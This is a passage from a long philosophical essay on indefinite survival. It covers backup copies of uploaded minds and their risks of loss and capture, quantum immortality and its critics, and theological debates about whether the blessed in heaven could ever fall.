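A frozen brain sits in one place, where a single fire could destroy it. If someone scanned that brain and ran it as software, they could store copies all over the world, and the person would survive as long as any copy did. This assumes that a restored copy is the same person, which many philosophers dispute. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) called such minds "uploads" in *If Uploads Come First* and expected backups to make them nearly immortal, since after a fatal accident somebody would load the latest backup into a new brain and body.

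Sandberg and Armstrong asked how many copies a person would need for a real chance of never dying. They found that surprisingly few are enough, about ten for a billion-year-old. The hazard keeps falling because somebody keeps adding copies, whereas nothing guaranteed a continued fall in the earlier cases.

### How many copies are enough

Suppose that each copy has a chance µ of disappearing in a given year, independently of the others, and that whoever maintains the copies replaces any lost ones before the next year begins. The person then dies only if all N copies disappear in the same year, which has probability µ^N. If µ is 1%, the yearly risk of death is one in 10,000 with two copies, one in ten billion with five, and one in 10^20 with ten.

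A fixed number of copies still fails eventually, because the yearly risk µ^N stays constant. Ten copies would last 10^20 years on average, about seven billion times the present age of the universe. For the mind to last forever, N must grow fast enough that the yearly risks have a finite sum.

Adding one copy every year would be more than enough. The yearly risks would be µ, µ², µ³ and so on, a geometric series that sums to µ/(1 − µ), or about 1% when µ is 1%. But the person would need a billion copies by the billionth year. Sandberg and Armstrong therefore try a much slower schedule, in which the number of copies in year t is log_a(t) for some base a, so the person gains one copy each time their age multiplies by a.

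The proof rests on one identity. The yearly risk µ^(log_a t) equals t^(log_a µ), since the logarithm of either expression to base a is log_a(t) × log_a(µ). Because µ is below 1, log_a(µ) is negative, so the risk has the form 1/t^b, where b = log(1/µ)/log(a). Hazards of this form have a finite sum exactly when b is greater than 1, and b is greater than 1 exactly when a is less than 1/µ. The condition on the base is therefore

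1 < a < 1/µ

If each copy has a 1% chance of disappearing every year, the base must be below 100. If the chance is 50%, the base must be below 2, so the person must gain a copy somewhat more often than each time their age doubles.

Under the formula, the person would start with no copies, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Adding one copy throughout fixes this. The number of copies is then 1 + log10(t), rounded up to a whole number, and µ is set to 1%.

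| Year | Copies | Chance of losing them all that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 7 | 1 in 10^14 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10^100 | 101 | 1 in 10^202 |

Before rounding, the risk in year t is 0.01/t². Multiplying the yearly survival chances, 1 − 0.01/t², over all years gives exactly sin(0.1π)/(0.1π), or about 0.984. Rounding up can only add copies, so the person has at least a 98.4% chance of surviving for ever. The actual chance is about 98.9%, and nearly all the risk falls in the first year, when there is only one copy. With one extra copy throughout, the chance rises to 99.99%.

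A slightly slower schedule, with base 100, fails. Its risk before rounding is 0.01/t, the slowly falling hazard that is certain to strike eventually. Rounding up the number of copies doesn't prevent this, because every hundredfold increase in age still adds about 1% to the total risk. This schedule gives the person six copies in the billionth year, compared with ten on the schedule that works.

However, there is no slowest schedule that works. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that repeating one of a successful schedule's numbers for an extra year slows it further. This lowers the chance of survival, but never to zero.

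The person in the example gains only nine copies in a billion years, so nearly all the copying is to replace lost ones. With ten copies, each at a 1% annual risk, one is lost every ten years on average, so the maintainers would have to make about 99 million replacements over a billion years. Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for the rate of copying divides by µ, the share of copies that disappear, when it should divide by 1 − µ, the share left to copy from. Their conclusion that the required rate never grows without limit still holds after this correction.

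### If each copy becomes safer

So far the danger to each copy has stayed constant, but Sandberg and Armstrong also apply the scheme to their falling hazards, k/t^α. A single copy is enough when α is greater than 1. When α is between 0 and 1, they conclude that the number of copies must still grow with the logarithm of time.

That requirement is stricter than necessary. With N copies, the chance of losing them all in year t is k^N/t^(αN), and these chances have a finite sum whenever αN is greater than 1, so any fixed number of copies above 1/α is enough. Suppose each copy's risk is 1% divided by the square root of t, so that α is one half. With two copies, the chance of losing both in year t is 0.0001/t, and this is certain to happen eventually. With three copies, the total risk over all time is about 2.6 in a million. Sandberg and Armstrong overestimate the requirement because they rescale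 time to make the risk constant, which in effect assumes that maintainers replace lost copies only once per rescaled period. Later periods each last many years, and maintainers can replace lost copies every year.

So the number of copies has to keep growing only if each copy stops getting safer, or gets safer extremely slowly. A person could rely on engineers to keep improving the storage, maintainers to keep adding copies, or both.

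### One cause that reaches every copy

The protection that backups give depends on the copies failing independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "a very hard problem" in practice. Ten copies are little better than one if they all orbit the same unstable star.

The scheme can tolerate partial dependence between copies as long as adding more keeps pushing the risk towards zero. Suppose half the copies are in a single building, so that those all survive or perish together. Eighteen copies then do as well as ten independent ones. If 90% are in the building, it takes 90 copies. Even if it took 2^N linked copies to match N independent ones, about a thousand could replace the ten independent copies needed in the billionth year.

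Extra copies do not protect against a *common-mode failure*, a single cause that destroys or corrupts every copy at once. Suppose the yearly risk of such a failure is one in a million. If three copies each have an independent 1% yearly risk of being lost, the chance of losing all three that way in the same year is also one in a million. The person's total yearly risk is then about two in a million, and their life expectancy is about half a million years. Adding seven more copies removes almost all of the independent risk but raises life expectancy only to about a million years, and further copies add almost nothing.

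More copies can even make matters worse. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups might tempt terrorists. Hanson also raises the possibility that uploads might go mad "in some now unknown way" after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If so, the cause would be present in every copy that had lived long enough, wherever it was stored. The maintainers could only restore a younger backup and lose the years since.

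Some common-mode failures come from maintenance. The system that checks the copies may fail to detect that one has disappeared, or may replace it with a faulty copy. Sandberg and Armstrong propose copying the maintenance system too. Several independent systems would maintain the minds, and a higher system would replace any of those systems that broke. The number of maintenance systems would also grow with the logarithm of time. The arrangement resembles a tree that very slowly grows taller and replaces its broken leaves and branches.

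This protects against random faults in the branches, but not against a mistake in the tree's design or outside events that could destroy the whole tree. Sandberg and Armstrong accept that such dangers will eventually dominate. The most extreme is a universe in which matter can no longer store information. Physical room for the copies is a much smaller concern. Their number only has to grow with the logarithm of time, and a civilisation spreading at close to the speed of light could for a long time increase it with the cube of time.

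The theorem therefore covers one part of the danger completely. The rest comes from common-mode risks, which can destroy every copy at once. These risks must fall fast enough that their total over all time is finite, and somebody has to make that happen by other means.

### Why no test could confirm the safety

Engineers already try to keep data safe by copying, checking and repairing it. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, asks how reliable their systems would have to be to meet a fairly modest goal, an even chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) undamaged for a century.

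A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits, the ones and zeros that computers store. Suppose each bit flips at random, as a radioactive atom decays, and its half-life is the time in which it has a 50% chance of flipping. For a petabyte to have a 50% chance of lasting a century without a flip, each bit's half-life must be a hundred years times the number of bits. That is 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

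To test a system against this standard within a year, engineers could monitor a thousand petabytes. If the system barely met the standard, about seven of the thousand would have a flipped bit (Rosenthal's figure is five). The engineers would have to check every bit against its correct value, with less than a 1 in 10^19 chance of a mistake in each check.

Manufacturers nevertheless advertise enormous reliability figures, such as Sun Microsystems' claim of a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years for one storage system. Rosenthal imagines a company that tests such a claim by watching all 200,000 systems it sells, worth ten billion dollars, for their full ten-year service lives, which would yield only about two million system-years of evidence. If no system lost any data, the company could say with 95% confidence only that each system's risk of data loss was below about 1.5 in a million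 per year. The advertised figures come instead from models, which usually assume that disks fail independently and that the software has no bugs.

Measurements contradict both assumptions. In a six-month test at CERN, the European physics laboratory, about one byte in 800 million was permanently corrupted without an error message. Rosenthal calculates that storage would have to become at least a billion times more reliable to meet his standard. A study of 1.5 million disks found significant correlations between failures. Another study found that every method disk arrays use to repair themselves had flaws that could lose data. At one American supercomputer centre, staff mistakes reportedly caused three-quarters of all data losses over twenty years.

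These figures are from 2010 or earlier, and Rosenthal's standard is probably stricter than a mind would need. He counts one flipped bit as a failure, but a person might not notice thousands, and error-correcting codes can repair a lot of damage. But his point about testing does not depend on the age of the figures or on the standard.

The ten copies in the example supposedly have a one in 10^20 chance of all disappearing in a given year, a risk too small to observe. Engineers could easily measure the 1% risk to a single copy and raise it to the tenth power, but the result is valid only if the copies fail independently, which is in doubt. Even a billion years without a disaster would not settle the question, because that record would be compatible with a one in a billion chance per year of all the copies failing from a shared cause, which is a hundred billion times the calculated risk.

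Rosenthal says data is safer when there are more copies, when the copies are more independent of each other, and when they are checked more often. He advises keeping data on different kinds of system, because one software bug can damage every copy held on identical machines. Identical machines are cheaper to buy and run, however. A copy that nobody checks adds little protection. Someone preserving a mind would do better to pay for a fourth copy with different hardware, software and staff than for ten more of the same kind.

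### Losing every copy and losing control of one

A person with backups dies only if every copy disappears, but a captor needs to steal only one copy to put that person in hell. Spreading copies around therefore protects against death but increases the danger of capture.

Sandberg and Armstrong do not calculate the risk of capture, and the numbers that follow are not theirs. Suppose each copy has a constant one in a billion chance of being captured each year. On the schedule above, the person starts with fewer than ten copies, then keeps ten for most of the first billion years, for a total of about 9.9 billion years of copy storage. If the copies last that long, the expected number of captures is about 9.9.

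| After | Chance that every copy has disappeared | Chance that someone has captured at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 0.0004% |
| 1 million years | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 billion years | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| for ever | 1.1% | 98.9% |

Only the 1.1% who die first avoid capture, and nearly all of them die in the first year. This is a severe case of the competing risks that face people who stop ageing. The backups cut the yearly risk of death from one in 100 to one in 10^20, but raise the yearly risk of capture from one in a billion to one in 100 million. A person with no backups would have only about a one in ten million chance of capture before death.

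Anyone who counts a copy's survival as their own should also count a copy's torture as their own. It is consistent to treat each copy as a separate person instead, so that nobody's own risk of capture ever rises above one in a billion a year. But on that view backups have no benefit, because each copy still faces its own 1% risk of death and isn't helped if another copy survives.

Theft is also harder to detect than loss. Maintainers can notice that a copy has been destroyed and replace it, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so they will still find every copy intact when they check. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that people in software form could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Even if the maintainers discover the theft, making another copy does not help the mind that is held captive.

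A thief can also make more copies. Hanson warned in 1994 that a single theft could lead to "millions of illicit copies tortured into working as slaves". If a captor keeps one copy with the usual 1% yearly risk of loss, the captivity lasts a century on average. Counting all copies together, the person then spends about one year in captivity for every ten million years of freedom. If each captor makes a million copies that last as long, the ratio rises to about one year in captivity for every ten of freedom.

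Each copy is then held only temporarily. But Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem is equally useful to a captor. A captor who backs up a person on the schedule above, and avoids common-mode failures, has a 98.9% chance of holding that person for ever.

### What would have to fall

To keep the total risk from both dangers finite, two sums over all time must be finite. The first adds up the yearly risk that all the copies disappear together, from any cause. The second adds up the yearly risk of capture per copy, multiplied by the number of copies a thief could use. More copies lower the part of the first sum that comes from copies being lost separately, but they raise the second sum.

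The extra copies matter little if the risk of capture falls fast. Suppose the risk starts at one in a million per copy and falls as the inverse square of time. The expected number of captures over all time is then about 2.4 in a million with the growing set of copies and 1.6 in a million with a single copy. The scheme fails if the capture risk stops falling.

Some defences make a mind harder to steal but easier to destroy. Hanson expects uploads to prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy themselves if anyone breaks in, and to be wary of travelling as data over a network. In *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, an essay published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, the writer would like his own upload to have strong encryption, a remote location-finder and a function that erases it if it is stolen.

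Backups make self-destruction much more attractive than it is for someone with one life. If the off switch in the cryonics debate misfired, its owner could lose almost everything. For a mind with backups, a self-destruct device that misfires once a century only doubles the yearly risk to each copy, from 1% to 2%. On the same schedule, the chance of surviving for ever falls from 98.9% to about 97.6%, and one extra copy raises it to 99.95%. If the device also foils 999 thefts out of 1,000, the expected number of captures in a billion years falls from 9.9 to about 0.01. The survival figures hold only if the misfires are independent. A bug or a forged signal that set off every device at once would be a common-mode failure.

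A more ambitious defence would make stolen code useless for torture. Christiano (2021), in *secure homes for digital people*, describes a way to scramble a program so that people can run it but not read or alter it. The program would contain both the mind and a virtual home, and the home would control everything that reached the mind. A thief could run the whole package but could not bypass the home to torture the person inside. With present methods, this would slow the program by a factor of roughly ten billion. Christiano thinks the slowdown could eventually fall to a factor of two, though he also finds 10,000 plausible. He doubts that most digital people would ever use this defence.

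The scrambling does not stop a thief from restarting the same mind a billion times, with a different message each time, until one persuades it to let its guard down. Christiano therefore adds a small piece of trusted hardware that approves each new input only once, which keeps the mind to a single timeline. A commenter noticed that this also blocks ordinary backups, because restoring one means running an earlier state again, unless someone has saved every input since the backup. The commenter suggested that trusted parties could certify that the current version was gone and then allow a restart. That could work, but a thief who deceived or bribed those parties could also restart the mind.

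Cryptography offers a neater solution for stored copies. A file can be split into five shares so that any three are enough to rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. If each share has a 1% yearly risk of loss, the chance of losing three or more in one year is about one in 100,000. A thief would also need three, and the chance of that is around one in 10^26 if thefts are independent and the owners issue fresh shares every year. Both risks fall further as the number of shares grows, provided it always takes a majority to rebuild the file. Protection against theft depends as heavily on independence as protection against loss does, because an attacker who found one flaw in the software at all five sites could take every share at once.

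But a person has to be running to live, and ordinary computers need the whole mind in one place to run it. With one running copy and a capture risk of one in a billion a year, the expected number of captures in a billion years is one, even if nobody steals a stored copy. That is far better than 9.9, but over endless time, anyone who does not die first is still certain to be captured.

The risk to the running copy depends largely on other people. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether brain emulation could be catastrophic for society as a whole and concluded that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They tentatively favour the view that computers can be made secure. A general advantage for defenders isn't enough to protect a single mind over astronomical time, because the advantage would have to keep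 growing.

A mind would also be safer if people had less reason to steal its copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most uploads to fear that theft of their minds could lead to torture and slavery, but he also argues that cheap copying would push wages so low that owning slaves would bring little profit. Low profits would deter only captors who want labour, as with revived patients.

Chomanski observes that people are less vulnerable when several independent providers can meet their needs, and he concludes that competing institutions would protect digital minds better than a single central one. His argument parallels the theorem and has the same weakness. With ten independent hosts, a person is very unlikely to be left without one, but if each needs a full, readable copy, any of the ten could abuse it. A single host is worse in another way, because if it turned cruel, no free copy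 would be left to look for the captives. A person could reasonably store shares of their mind with many hosts but run it on very few, and those few would have to become steadily more trustworthy for as long as the person lived.

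## Survival guaranteed by branching worlds

Backup copies protect a mind only while somebody maintains them. According to one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everyone constantly splits into slightly different versions without anyone's help. The American philosopher David Lewis argued that if this interpretation is true, people should expect never to die, and that this should terrify them.

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its wave function, which generally includes several possible outcomes of a measurement, but people who make the measurement see only one. The usual explanation is that the wave function collapses at random to that outcome. The MIT Press Reader's *The Many-Worlds Theory, Explained* points out that the theory's equations contain no collapse. In the mid-1950s, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed doing without collapse. On his view, every outcome happens,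 each on its own branch of reality, where a version of the observer sees it. The branches have different weights, which physicists calculate with the Born rule. If an atom has a 50% chance of decaying within an hour, the branches on which it decays carry half the total weight. Supporters of this *many-worlds interpretation* like its simplicity, but it has rivals, and no experiment has yet decided between them.

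### Lewis's argument and its corollary

Lewis gave "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" as a lecture in 2001, a few months before he died, and it appeared in a journal in 2004. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a radioactive atom and a device that releases poison if the atom decays. If a person takes the cat's place, then after an hour the person is alive on half the branches by weight and dead on the other half.

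Lewis held that people facing such a split should expect experiences in proportion to the weights of the branches. But nobody experiences being dead, so he concluded that they should divide their expectations among only the branches on which they survive, which makes them certain of surviving. The same reasoning applies outside the box. Every cause of death is ultimately a quantum process, so there is always some branch, however small its weight, on which the person escapes. If many-worlds is true, people should therefore expect to survive every danger they meet.

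The calculation leaves out the branches without a survivor and scales up the weights of the rest to total 100%, a step called renormalisation. After thirty hours in the box, with a fresh atom each hour, the branches with a survivor have about one billionth of the original weight. Under Lewis's rule, the person should still have been certain, before entering, that they would survive.

This rule guarantees survival but not health. Suppose an accident kills a person on 90% of branches, cripples them on 9.9% and leaves them unharmed on 0.1%. The ordinary chance of ending up crippled is 9.9%, but counting only the branches where they survive, it is 99%. The next accident or illness then happens to someone already injured. Because there are far more ways to be barely alive than to be well, the person should expect their body and mind to decline without end, always near death. They should also expect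 to be alone, because on most branches where they survive, everyone they love has died at the usual age.

Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, calls this "the prospect of eternal quantum torment". The hellish state would be permanent because Lewis's rule removes death, the only way out. In terms of competing risks, the rule sets the risk of death to zero and leaves the risk of hell unchanged.

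Lewis did not think anyone was in this position. He rejected many-worlds, mainly because of its trouble with probability, and tentatively preferred a theory in which collapses really happen. According to the philosopher David Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), Lewis saw the corollary as a reason to wish, but not to believe, that many-worlds is false.

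The idea has still frightened people. A 22-year-old wrote to a University of Illinois physics site because her boyfriend feared being trapped forever in pain. The site replied in *Quantum Suicide?* that there is no reason to think quantum mechanics implies anything so horrible. Several leading supporters of many-worlds, including David Deutsch, Sean Carroll and Lev Vaidman, also reject the argument that branching guarantees survival. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre warns that it would be extremely foolish and selfish to let the idea guide any decision about life and death.

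### Whether to count the branches where one dies

Papineau was replying to the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, who had argued in 2000 that many-worlds would make it sensible to get into the box. Papineau found that this argument tacitly assumes people should weigh only what happens to their surviving successors. They could just as well weigh what happens on every branch, whether or not they are there to experience it. In that case the box offers a 50% chance of something very bad, just as it would in a single world.

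He looked for a reason to prefer the first premise and found none. One possible reason is that only experiences matter, so a branch without any counts neither for nor against. But a person can care whether their secret garden flourishes after they die, even if nobody ever sees it. And if a future containing good experiences is valuable, a future without them is worse. The proposal would also wrongly imply that death is no loss even if there is only one world.

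A second candidate is that whoever comes out of the box will be certain of having survived, so the person should already be certain when going in. Papineau calls this premature renormalisation. The survivor knows something that the person going in does not, and when the person decides, the weight of survival is only 50%. Finally, someone might hold that a branch exists only if a mind observes it, so there would be no branches without observers to worry about. Most versions of many-worlds do not make a branch's existence depend on observation.

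In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, Papineau (2004) also argues, against Lewis, that a person facing a fifty-fifty experiment should expect the branch where they die as much as the branch where they survive.

If Papineau is right, the chance of being crippled in the accident goes back to 9.9%, and the crippled survivor can die later like anyone else. The branches of endless decline still exist, but they have very little weight. Suppose a person is so frail that half of their remaining branches, by weight, end each year. Some version of them will reach any given age. But if each future year counts in proportion to its weight, the years left to them add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is one year. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *looking for answers about quantum immortality* similarly observed that most of a person's moments, by weight, lie within a few decades of the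 present.

One could object to discounting low-weight branches because a version of a person on a branch with a billionth of the original weight suffers as much as any other version. The same is true of everyday risks. If many-worlds is right, some version of every reader will suffer a horrible injury this afternoon, and people reasonably pay little attention to those branches because their weight is so low. Lewis's argument also depends on weights. On some branches a very old person is in perfect health, and we should expect decline only because those branches have low weight.

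Carroll adds that once a person splits, the versions are different people, so the survival of one does not compensate the one who dies. A thought experiment in Bruce's *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004) supports this view. In it, a scientist will copy you while you sleep. You will wake in your own bed, and the copy will wake in a laboratory cage, where the scientist will test it for a few hours and then destroy it. Few people would go to bed untroubled just because one of the two will wake up at home.

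### What the critics have to accept

A recent philosophy paper, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that Papineau's position is tenable but has serious drawbacks. The argument is aimed at supporters of many-worlds, such as Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace, who want to believe in a universal wave function and not much else.

Papineau says that a person going into the box has a 50% chance of survival. The paper objects that on many-worlds every outcome happens, so there are weights but no chances, and how a person should use the weights is what is in dispute. There would be a real chance of dying if two people had been in the box all along, exactly alike so far, and neither knew which of them would die. This is David Lewis's own account of what happens when a person splits. But it requires a fact about which of the two someone is, beyond all the physical and psychological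 facts about them. Carroll denies that there are such facts, and Wallace doubts that there are.

The critics could instead claim that any rational person must care about every branch, including branches in which that person does not exist. That would add an objective truth about value to a picture of the world that was supposed to contain little besides physics. According to the paper, critics who accept neither commitment must admit that there is no fact of the matter about whether to expect survival.

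Papineau denies that someone who looks back on a long run of escapes has evidence for many-worlds, because many-worlds guarantees only that somebody survives, not that it will be this person. The philosopher Roger White raises the same kind of objection to explaining why the constants of physics permit life by appealing to a multiverse. The existence of many other universes would make it likely that some universe suits life, but not that this one does. The paper argues that either both objections succeed or both fail. A critic who uses Papineau's would therefore also have to give up multiverse explanations of the constants, though Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all treated such explanations as viable.

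A critic who cares about every branch has to admit that physics doesn't oblige anyone to mind dying, but this seems easy to accept, because the critic can go on minding it. The paper anticipates this reply and answers with a story about a civilisation that still exists after twenty years, although its reactors should have destroyed it within minutes. The paper predicts that the civilisation's people would gradually stop being afraid and come to expect survival. Perhaps they would, but people can get used to a danger without being safe from it, as those who live under volcanoes do. The story also covers only the survivors, who in this scenario are a vanishing fraction of those who ran the risk.

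A more important limit is that the paper covers only deaths too sudden for anyone to notice them coming. Such deaths leave no injured survivors, so someone who accepted the whole argument would expect to come through them unharmed, whereas the torment Lewis describes comes from injuries and slow illnesses. The philosopher Charles Sebens points out that any delay between the split and the death restores the ordinary odds, because for a short time several versions of the person are alive and each has reason to wonder whether they are about to die.

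### How consciousness fails

Aranyosi accepts Lewis's premises but rejects the conclusion that people should expect torment. Suffering requires consciousness, not just life, and people usually lose consciousness before they die. He reasons that if people should expect only experiences, they should leave out the branches on which they lose consciousness, which begin earlier than the branches on which they die. A person about to be run over should therefore expect the car to miss, or not to hit them hard, rather than expect to lie crippled in the road.

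Aranyosi also argues, as quoted in Turchin's *Forever and Again* (2018), that the more damaged a brain is, the less it can suffer, and that people who come out of a coma remember very little. He concludes that the alternative to good health is an endless life spent almost entirely unconscious, with very brief moments of possibly painful awareness. He does not claim to know which of these two futures has more weight, only that together they have far more than Lewis's.

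The second future is much better than constant agony, though it still sounds grim. If the painful moments totaled one second a year, they would add up to about twelve days over a million years, and the person would remember none of them.

The argument about the car is less secure. Aguirre points out that if the filter excluded losing consciousness, nobody could experience falling asleep or going under an anaesthetic. The obvious reply is that a sleeper's next experience is waking up. But some accident victims also wake up, badly injured, and by the same reasoning those branches count. A participant in *QTI and eternal torment*, an online discussion that Nick Prince began in 2012, asked why a coma should be different from deep sleep. Prince suspected that injuries would still build up.

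The same participant's deeper objection was that a version of the person exists on every branch that contains any experience, even if that branch is certain to end in death a minute later. Someone who lies awake in the road for ten minutes experiences those ten minutes, and the chance of this happening was the ordinary statistical one. The filter does not remove a branch because it will end badly. Aranyosi's first argument therefore works for a blow that knocks a person out at once, but not for a slow death. Turchin lists conditions that can last a long time without dulling consciousness: cancer, depression, full-body paralysis and locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake but almost unable to move.

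Aranyosi's point about brain damage is less vulnerable to these objections, and Lewis's own reasoning supports it. If there are more ways to be barely alive than to be well, there are also more ways to be barely conscious than to be wide awake and in pain. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped popularize quantum immortality, says that dying is usually gradual and that awareness fades along the way. Someone who declined for long enough would probably lose most of the capacity to suffer, though the years before that could still be terrible.

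### Which survivor is the same person

Lenart (2019) asks which of the many versions counts as the same person. Lewis thought of a person as a whole made up of stages spread out in time. Lenart combines this view with Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, which holds that a later person is you only if nobody else continues you more closely. Lenart concludes that most people's histories do not include the miserable eternal life, so almost nobody has anything to fear from it.

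This kind of theory is most useful when a healthier version of the person exists. If an accident cripples one version and leaves another unharmed, the unharmed one may be the closer continuer. But if the accident kills every version it doesn't cripple, no healthier version survives to be the closer continuer. The same problem arises at age 130, when hardly any version of a person is well.

Even where the theory works, it only changes whose suffering it is. The crippled version still exists, remembers the same childhood and is in just as much pain. The theory might comfort someone who dreads the future only for their own sake. Anyone who cares whether such suffering happens at all still has as much reason to mind it, though they can take into account how little weight those branches have.

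### Rescue, and who does the rescuing

Turchin accepts that endless suffering is possible but thinks an unaided decline is unlikely to last for thousands of years. The longer a dying person survives, the less weight survival by luck alone has, and eventually stranger explanations outweigh it, such as aliens arriving with a cure or a superintelligent AI reviving the person.

Suppose that each year a very frail person has a 50% chance of dying and a one in a trillion chance of a rescue that restores them to lasting health. After a hundred years, the branches on which they are still frail have a total weight of about one in 10^30. The branches on which they have been rescued have a total weight of about two in a trillion, over a billion billion times as much. Someone who knows only that they will be alive in a hundred years should therefore expect to be rescued, most likely in the first few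 years, when the branches on which they are still alive and frail have the most weight.

But the answer is very different if the person leaves out the dead branches one year at a time. Among the versions alive at the end of the first year, only about two in a trillion have met a rescuer. Those who are still frail face the same odds every year after that. By this method, the person should expect to wait about 500 billion years for a rescuer.

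So the same rule predicts either about two years of suffering or 500 billion for the same person, depending on how far ahead they look before leaving out the branches in which they die. This is a good reason to distrust the rule. If they keep those branches in the calculation, as Papineau recommends, they can expect roughly one more year and a tiny chance of rescue, whether they calculate year by year or all at once.

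Turchin's reassurance depends on the first method, which can also favour hellish kinds of survival. Maintaining backup copies reduces the chance that a mind will die. In Lewis's picture nobody is making survival safer. The danger on each branch stays the same, and survival looks certain only because the calculation leaves out the branches where the person has died. Leaving them out selects for whatever keeps people alive, whether that is a doctor or a torturer. Turchin says that an AI that tortures people for ever, although very improbable in advance, could be one of the most likely ways for a human being to survive almost for ever.

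Suppose a kind rescuer is a thousand times more likely than a cruel one. People saved by a kind rescuer have a one in a million chance of dying each year, perhaps because they are free to take risks or to end their lives. A cruel rescuer guards captives more closely, so their yearly chance is one in ten million. At first, about one rescued person in a thousand is a captive. After ten million years, the share of free people still alive is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, compared with e^(−1), or 37%, of captives. Captives then make up about 89% of the survivors by weight.

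The captor never became more common during those ten million years. More of the free people died, and the rule leaves the dead out of the count. If kind rescuers protected people better than the captor did, captives' share of the survivors would fall instead, but nothing about branching worlds makes kind rescuers better protectors. Under Papineau's rule, the person's chance of ever becoming a captive remains about one in 500 trillion.

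## Free agents with endless time to go wrong

Accidents and captors can harm people, but people can also ruin their own lives by choosing badly. If someone stays free for ever and has some chance each day of making a disastrous choice, endless time seems to guarantee that they will make it. Christian thinkers faced this problem some 1,700 years before anyone froze a body or imagined copying a mind. They believed that the blessed live in heaven for ever, and the many who also believed that the blessed keep their free will had to explain why none of them would ever fall into sin.

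### Souls that rise and fall

In *On the Principles* (*De Principiis*), the third-century theologian Origen held that the soul is immortal and that, over endless ages and many worlds, it may sink from the highest good to the lowest evil or climb back again. On this view, neither bliss nor misery is permanent. A soul can begin with small offences and end up as wicked as a demon, then slowly recover through many severe punishments. In a fragment of the same book, angels may become humans or demons, and demons may rise again.

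It is less clear that Origen thought souls would go on falling for ever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of his critics attribute that doctrine to him, and Fürst, a historian of early Christianity, notes that Origen never claimed certain knowledge of such things. Origen wrote that a soul may fall and that some souls remain good. A soul that may fall is certain to fall eventually only if its chance of falling stays above some fixed level greater than zero, or declines so slowly that the total over all time is infinite.

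In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine took Origen to be teaching that souls alternate endlessly between happiness and misery. He thought Origen deserved no credit for mercy, since this doctrine condemned even the saints to suffer again. He gives his full objection earlier in the book, against philosophers who believed that history runs in cycles and returns even wise souls to misery. He argues that if a soul in bliss knows misery is coming, it is afraid, and if it doesn't know, its happiness rests on a mistake. He adds that such souls would have more to look forward to while suffering than while happy, and that no one could love God wholeheartedly while expecting to end up hating him.

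The philosophers Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, restate the objection by comparing two people who enjoy the same delights in heaven, only one of whom is certain of keeping them. The person who is certain is happier, so the other lacks the greatest possible happiness, which heaven is supposed to provide.

This is a stricter standard than a finite total risk. Someone with a one in a million chance of ever falling is safe for most purposes but still lacks certainty. If ten billion people each had that chance, about ten thousand would fall, whereas Augustine was sure that no good angel would ever become a devil.

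The objection is persuasive as a claim about perfect happiness, but it goes too far as a claim about whether a long life is worth having. A person who suffers for a century in every million years is happy 99.99% of the time, and Augustine would call all of that happiness false. But people can know that their health or their marriage might fail without being deceived or terrified, and most would still call themselves happy.

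Augustine's own solution is a different kind of freedom. He says the first human beings were able not to sin, but the blessed will be unable to sin. He compares this with death, since Adam was able not to die and the blessed will be unable to die. He argues that the blessed will still be free, because God cannot sin either and nobody concludes that God is unfree. Human beings do not have this inability by nature, so God has to give it to them. In terms of hazard rates, God sets the risk of wrongdoing to zero and keeps it there.

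### A request that comes every day

The philosopher Pruss (2016), in *Eternal nagging, endless second chances and hell*, gives a modern version of the problem that needs no theology. Jabba the Hutt, the giant slug-like gangster from *Star Wars*, asks you for a passionate kiss. You refuse, and he asks again every day after that. Suppose your chance of agreeing never falls below one in a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. By the product rule, your chance of refusing every time shrinks towards zero as the days pass. If you both live for ever, you are practically certain to kiss him one day, however much he disgusts you. The same is true of any repeated risk that never falls below a fixed level above zero.

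A commenter objected that nobody ever finishes living an infinite number of days. Pruss replied that the argument hardly needs infinite time, because the kiss is already practically certain within 10^googolplex years. That is true, but 10^googolplex years is vastly longer than astronomical time. Over 10^100 years, a daily chance of one in a googolplex still adds up to practically zero.

Pruss also considers the case where your chance of agreeing can keep falling toward zero. Each refusal might change your character and make the next refusal more likely. If your chance of agreeing halved every time, you might well never agree.

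### Character as a way to lower the risk

Pawl and Timpe use the same mechanism to explain why the blessed never fall. They think people's free choices on earth can gradually form a character that makes wrongdoing impossible. They say that neither of them could choose to torture an innocent child for a nickel, because they can see no good reason to do it. A person's character affects what they count as a reason and how much weight they give it. In Pawl and Timpe's view, people in heaven would see no good reason to commit any sin, so they could not choose to sin.

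The character of the blessed would rule out wrongdoing, but they could still choose among good actions. They could sing in the choir or play the harp, and pray for all their descendants or for one friend. Pawl and Timpe consider the blessed free because the blessed formed that character themselves, through earlier choices they could have made differently.

A person's own past conduct lowers the hazard, which is different from having a guard who keeps temptation away. Pawl and Timpe imagine a man, Smith, who is prone to adultery, and whose wife knows which situations would tempt him and steers him clear of them all. Smith behaves perfectly but has not become a better man, just as a coward does not become brave by staying away from the front line. His good behaviour also lasts only as long as his wife keeps watch.

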